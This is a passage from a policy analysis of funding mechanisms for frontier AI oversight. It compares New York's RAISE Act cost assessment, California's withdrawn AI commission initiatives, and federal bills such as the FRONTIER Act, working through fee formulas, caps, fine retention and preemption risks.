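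A revenue formula also needs a definition of revenue. The act uses the combined gross revenue of a developer and all its affiliates to determine which developers are large, but it does not require the Department to use that figure for the shares. If only $10 billion of A's revenue came from AI, while the other four companies earned all their revenue from AI, a formula based on AI revenue would cut A's share from $5 million to about $900,000 and raise B's from $3 million to about $5.5 million. Companies would have a strong reason to dispute which sales count as AI, and the Department would have to audit their claims. Total revenue is easier to verify, but using it would charge a technology conglomerate for its advertising or retail business.

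The business groups CalChamber, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet criticized the $500 million threshold when California adopted it. They argued that small companies can also build dangerous models, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They also quoted a warning from Newsom's expert group that size thresholds can cover large companies from other industries that are only exploring AI. New York uses the same threshold to determine who pays its fee, so a large retailer that trained a single frontier model could owe the largest fee.

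### Few payers and no stated cap

Because there are so few payers, losing one would matter most under a revenue formula. If A in the example stopped operating in New York, the other four developers would each pay twice as much, because A had been paying half the total. The Department could reduce the increase with a reserve or spread it over several years, but section 1428 provides for neither. However, a developer of A's size is unlikely to leave New York over a few million dollars.

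The only limit in Section 1428 is the cost of administering the act, which is determined by the Department's own decisions about hiring, rules and overhead. The section sets no separate cap on the total or on any company's share. A legislature can add such a cap, as California did with its telephone surcharge for 911 service. The state divides its authorized spending by the number of telephone lines, but it cannot charge more than 80 cents per line per month, according to the Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review. In early 2026 the charge was 41 cents.

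A cap on the RAISE Act's assessment would make developers' charges more predictable, but it could leave the office short of money when its work increased, for example after a series of serious incidents. A requirement to publish the budget and the calculation of each share would give developers some protection without this risk. The Legislature also has some control, because New York's constitution requires an appropriation before the state spends money from its funds. That limits what the office can spend but does not determine how the Department divides the assessment among developers.

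### The risk of federal preemption

Federal law could end the assessment before the Department collects it routinely. President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider an obstacle to a "minimally burdensome national standard", and his later policy framework calls for preempting state laws that regulate AI development. DWT warned that the New York and California laws could be prime targets.

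If a court blocked SB 53, California would lose no fee revenue, and the Legislature could move the General Fund money elsewhere. If a court blocked the RAISE Act, New York would lose the assessments but still have to pay the office's staff. The Department might also have to refund money it had already collected.

A court could also strike down only part of the RAISE Act, because the amendment lets the rest remain in force. If the court struck down section 1428 but kept the requirements for incident reports and safety frameworks, the office would keep most of its work and need another source of money. If it kept section 1428 but struck down most of the other duties, developers would still have to file statements and pay, though they should owe much less because the office would have little left to administer.

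## Proposals not enacted: ballot initiatives, federal bills and model legislation

The RAISE Act lets New York's regulator divide its costs among developers, but it doesn't set a rate. Two ballot initiatives that Alexander Oldham filed in California in December 2025 would instead have charged AI companies a percentage of their revenue. Oldham withdrew both in February 2026. Federal bills to oversee frontier models rely mostly on ordinary appropriations. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would charge developers only for the cost of registering them.

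### Initiative 25-0034: a share of California revenue

Oldham's *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (2026, state number 25-0034) would have created a seven-member California AI Safety Commission with the power to certify companies' plans for preventing harm, delay increases in their systems' capabilities, and fine the companies. The Commission would have regulated companies that did substantial frontier AI research in California, met at least two of six size criteria, and controlled a system above a capability threshold that the Commission would define.

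Each company would pay a fee when it registered and an assessment every year. The registration fee would be $5 million for companies with more than $1 billion in California-derived revenue, $1 million for those with $100 million to $1 billion, and $250,000 for those with less. California-derived revenue would mean gross revenue from users or customers in the state, which the Commission could estimate from billing addresses or users' locations.

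The Commission would set the rate of the annual assessment, up to 0.5% of a company's California-derived revenue. Each company would pay at least $50,000 and at most $20 million. A company with no revenue yet would pay according to its spending on AI research and development in California.

For a company with $2 billion in California-derived revenue, the ceiling would be $10 million a year. The initiative would credit the registration fee against the first assessment, so this company would pay $5 million at registration and at most another $5 million for the first year. The table shows the same calculation for four hypothetical companies.

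| California-derived revenue | Registration fee | Highest annual assessment | Most owed in the first year after the credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $250,000 | $250,000 | $0 |
| $150 million | $1 million | $750,000 | $0 |
| $2 billion | $5 million | $10 million | $5 million |
| $6 billion | $5 million | $20 million | $15 million |

The company with $150 million in revenue would pay $250,000 more at registration than its highest possible assessment, and the initiative had no rule for refunding the difference or carrying it forward. Any company with revenue between $100 million and $200 million would also overpay, as would larger ones if the Commission chose a low rate. The $20 million maximum would begin to reduce assessments at $4 billion in revenue. The company with $6 billion would pay at most 0.33% of its revenue.

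According to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026), the measure would probably have cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year, generally covered by fees, assessments and penalties. The four companies in the table would have paid at most $31 million a year in total, so the rates could plausibly have covered the cost if several large companies qualified. For example, a Commission costing $40 million a year would have needed four companies, each with $2 billion in California revenue, to pay the full 0.5%.

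The initiative did not require the Commission to match its assessments to its costs. In a bill, that omission would have made the charge hard to defend as a regulatory fee, but California voters can approve a state tax by a simple majority.

A company could also have avoided the payment by moving its research to another state, even if it kept its Californian customers, because the duty to pay depended on research in California and only the amount depended on sales there. The initiative required 90 days' notice before a company moved its main research operations and let the Commission impose conditions on the move. The Legislative Analyst's Office still thought companies might change their research or investment plans in response to the initiative, which would affect state and local tax revenue.

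### Start-up money and the California AI Safety Fund

SB 1047 provided no money for the period before the first fees arrived, and Oldham's initiative handled this better. Companies would have had to register within 90 days of the measure taking effect, while the Commission would have had 180 days to begin work. The Attorney General would have collected the registration fees in the meantime. If the fees were not enough to set up the Commission, the State Controller could have advanced up to $10 million from the General Fund, and the Commission would have had to repay the advance with interest within three years of the first annual assessments.

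The credit for registration fees would have made repayment harder, because the first assessments would have brought in less new money. With three payers that each had $2 billion in revenue, the Commission could have collected $15 million at registration and at most $15 million more from the first assessments. It would have had to run its first full year on that money and start repaying the advance.

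All of the money would have gone into a new California AI Safety Fund, which the state could have used only to administer the measure. The initiative had no continuous appropriation, so the Legislature would probably have had to approve the spending every year. Legislators could not have weakened the measure without the voters' approval, but they could perhaps have had much the same effect by approving a very small budget. The initiative would have let the Commission pay AI experts more than normal state salaries.

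The initiative also said the Commission "shall be funded entirely from regulated entities", but it listed gifts among the fund's sources and did not restrict who could give them. A donation from a regulated company would raise more doubts about the Commission's independence than a compulsory assessment, because the company could stop donating if it disliked a decision.

### A regulator that keeps its fines

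The Commission itself could have imposed civil penalties, which would have gone into the same fund. A company that seriously violated its plan for preventing harm would have faced a penalty of up to 15% of its California-derived revenue during the violation. If the company with $2 billion in revenue seriously violated its plan for a year, the penalty could reach $300 million, which is 30 times its highest annual assessment and enough to fund a commission with a $30 million annual budget for ten years.

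The objection to this arrangement is that the Commission would judge cases in which it had a financial interest. It could fill a gap in its budget by finding more violations or choosing larger fines. Even if the commissioners ignored the money, a company that received a large fine would have reason to question their motives. A commission short of money might also pursue the cases most likely to produce fines instead of the most dangerous ones.

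Letting a regulator keep fines has some merit, because cases against large technology companies are expensive and fines put that expense on the companies that broke the rules. Companies that had complied would benefit if the Commission used the money to lower the next year's assessments, but the initiative did not require this.

Oldham included some safeguards in the initiative. The Commission had to consider proportionality, culpability, harm, duration and the company's cooperation when it set a penalty. Commissioners could spend the money only on administering the measure, and because spending required an appropriation, the Legislature would probably have controlled any windfall. But the initiative did not cap the fund's balance or send surplus penalties to the General Fund. It also listed "bias favoring regulated entities" as a ground for removing a commissioner, but not bias against them.

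A court challenge could have made the problem worse by leaving the state with a commission that depended heavily on fines. The initiative listed the Commission and its power to impose penalties, but not the assessments, among the provisions that should survive if a court struck down others. It would have been safer to send the penalties to the General Fund, or to have a court set them, as SB 53 does when the Attorney General sues.

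### Initiative 25-0033 and the end of both measures

Oldham's other initiative, 25-0033, covered only large AI companies that were nonprofits or public benefit corporations (businesses that pursue a stated public benefit alongside profit). It would have created a separate commission within the state's Department of Justice. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-033* (2026), the commission could have charged each company 1% to 2% of its California gross revenue every year.

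A company with $2 billion in California revenue would therefore pay $20 million to $40 million, compared with at most $10 million under 25-0034. The Legislative Analyst's Office again expected costs in the tens of millions of dollars a year. Three such companies would together pay at least $60 million, even if the commission needed only half that. The General Fund might have had to provide millions or tens of millions of dollars before the first assessments arrived.

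Charging companies based on their legal form is hard to justify as a way to fund safety oversight. Two developers with equally capable models and equal sales would pay different amounts if only one had become a public benefit corporation. The charge makes more sense as payment for checking whether a company keeps its promises to the public, which was much of this commission's job. Even so, it would discourage companies from making those promises.

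The state cleared both initiatives for signature gathering in early February 2026. Each needed 546,651 valid signatures. Oldham withdrew them on February 26, so neither appeared on the November ballot (Ballotpedia, *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)* and *California Establish Public Benefit AI Accountability Commission Initiative (2026)*).

### Federal bills that rely on appropriations

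A federal bill that creates a program often contains an "authorization of appropriations", which specifies an amount that Congress may provide later. The authorization doesn't supply any money, and Congress can appropriate less or nothing.

The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce and authorized $50 million for it, without specifying annual amounts. Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced the bill on December 19, 2024, two weeks before that Congress ended. It would not have charged developers a fee, although it would have given the Office far more power over them than SB 53 or the RAISE Act gives any state agency.

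Before deploying a covered model, a developer would have had to notify the Office and submit the results of an evaluation the Office had designed. The Office could then have taken up to 90 days to review the model, and could have prohibited its release if it posed chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks that were not sufficiently mitigated. This process is closer to FDA drug approval than anything in the state laws is, so a fee per review would have been easy to justify.

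Other agencies would have borne some of the cost. The bill required eight of them, including the Department of Energy and the National Security Agency, to lend the Office at least one employee each for a year or more, and it did not provide for reimbursement. The Office could hire up to 50 people outside the normal federal rules on pay. It could fine violators up to $1 million a day, but the bill did not let it keep the fines, so by default they would have gone to the Treasury's general fund.

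In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed combining public money with fees. They published a draft for comment before formally introducing a bill (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The draft would establish the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in law, within the Department of Commerce. It would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 (Office of Representative Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*).

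CAISI could also charge fees to large frontier developers and to the independent verification organizations it would license to audit them. The draft uses the same $500 million revenue threshold for large developers as the California and New York laws. Trahan's summary does not give the fee amounts.

Funding CAISI with both fees and public money suits its range of work. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would have CAISI evaluate AI systems from foreign competitors, develop tools to detect synthetic content, and work on international standards. American developers do not cause most of those costs, so it is reasonable for taxpayers to pay them. Fees better suit the work of licensing auditors and reading their reports. Public money would also be steadier than fees from a handful of companies, if Congress appropriated it.

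### The FRONTIER Act's narrow fee

Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on July 23, 2026, with five cosponsors including Trahan (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The bill takes its frontier AI provisions from the broader draft (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). It omits the draft's $100 million authorization, and its fee covers only a small part of the work the bill creates.

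Section 4(k) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) closely follows the rule in New York's RAISE Act that large developers must file a disclosure statement and pay a fee. An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set fees "sufficient to offset the expenses of administering this subsection", which covers the disclosure statements and a public list of the developers that have filed them. New York's assessment, by contrast, covers the cost of administering the whole RAISE Act.

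The Department of Commerce would keep a register, and its Under Secretary would write rules for developers' safety frameworks, license the independent verification organizations, and review all of developers' incident reports. Large developers would also send a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If the developer requested a hearing, the Secretary would have to hold one and decide within 30 days.

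The bill provides no revenue for any of this and authorizes no specific amount. Congress could fund the work in its annual spending bills, but the Department would have to compete for the money. If the whole program cost $30 million a year, including $500,000 for the register, and ten developers split the register's cost equally through the fee, each would pay $50,000. Together they would cover less than 2% of the total.

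Even that money might not reach the Under Secretary, because the bill names no account for the fees and does not authorize the Department to spend them. The fees would probably go to the Treasury's general fund, which would compensate taxpayers for the cost of the register without adding to the Department's budget.

The bill improves on New York's version in two ways. A developer that failed to file or pay on time would owe $10,000 for each day of noncompliance, so the penalty would exceed a $50,000 fee within a week. New York's daily charge is $1,000, and it does not clearly apply to nonpayment. The bill also defines a large frontier developer partly by spending. The developer and its affiliates must have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years and had more than $50 million in gross revenue. This would include a laboratory that trained expensive models but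 sold little, although one with no sales would still be exempt.

Under the FRONTIER Act, private auditors would receive most of what developers spent on outside oversight. Every large developer would have to hire one each year to check its compliance with its own safety framework. Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed verification organization, which would report on them at least every six months. SB 1047's final version also relied on private audits, and it left developers free to choose a lenient auditor. The FRONTIER Act addresses this risk by banning payments that depend on the result of the annual audit and by letting the Under Secretary revoke a verification organization's license, but these safeguards depend on a federal office with no assured budget.

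The bill could also end New York's assessment. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reports. The section on audits mentions requirements to register as a condition of developing or releasing a model, which seems to describe New York's rule. It is unclear whether "new" would protect laws already in force. If it did not, developers would stop paying for New York's office and pay only for the federal register.

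As of mid-September 2026, the House had not voted on any of the 11 AI bills that committees approved over the summer (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### Permits and a tax on equity

The Center for AI Policy, a research organization in Washington, published the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act in April 2024 as model legislation for members of Congress to adapt. The act combined permits for AI development with a dedicated government office, hardware monitoring, changes to civil liability and emergency powers (Center for AI Policy, *Model Legislation*, 2024). A permit system makes a fee easier to collect, because a developer that needs a permit has a strong reason to pay promptly. It also makes the regulator more expensive, since officials must assess each application before the developer can proceed.

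The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would impose a one-time tax of 50% of the equity of the largest AI companies, and would apply to a new company once it recorded $200 million in annual AI sales. The shares would go into a public wealth fund so that all Americans could benefit from the growth of AI. The size of the tax is unrelated to the cost of regulation. A company worth $100 billion would hand over $50 billion in shares, more than 1,600 times the annual cost of a $30 million oversight office.

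If New York's regulator divides its costs among companies by revenue, it will have to decide how to treat a company that earns most of its money outside AI. The proposal would address this problem by requiring the largest companies to separate their AI businesses from the rest, so that the tax applied only to the AI part. Separation might be worth the trouble for a tax on half of a company's equity, but not for an oversight fee of a few million dollars.
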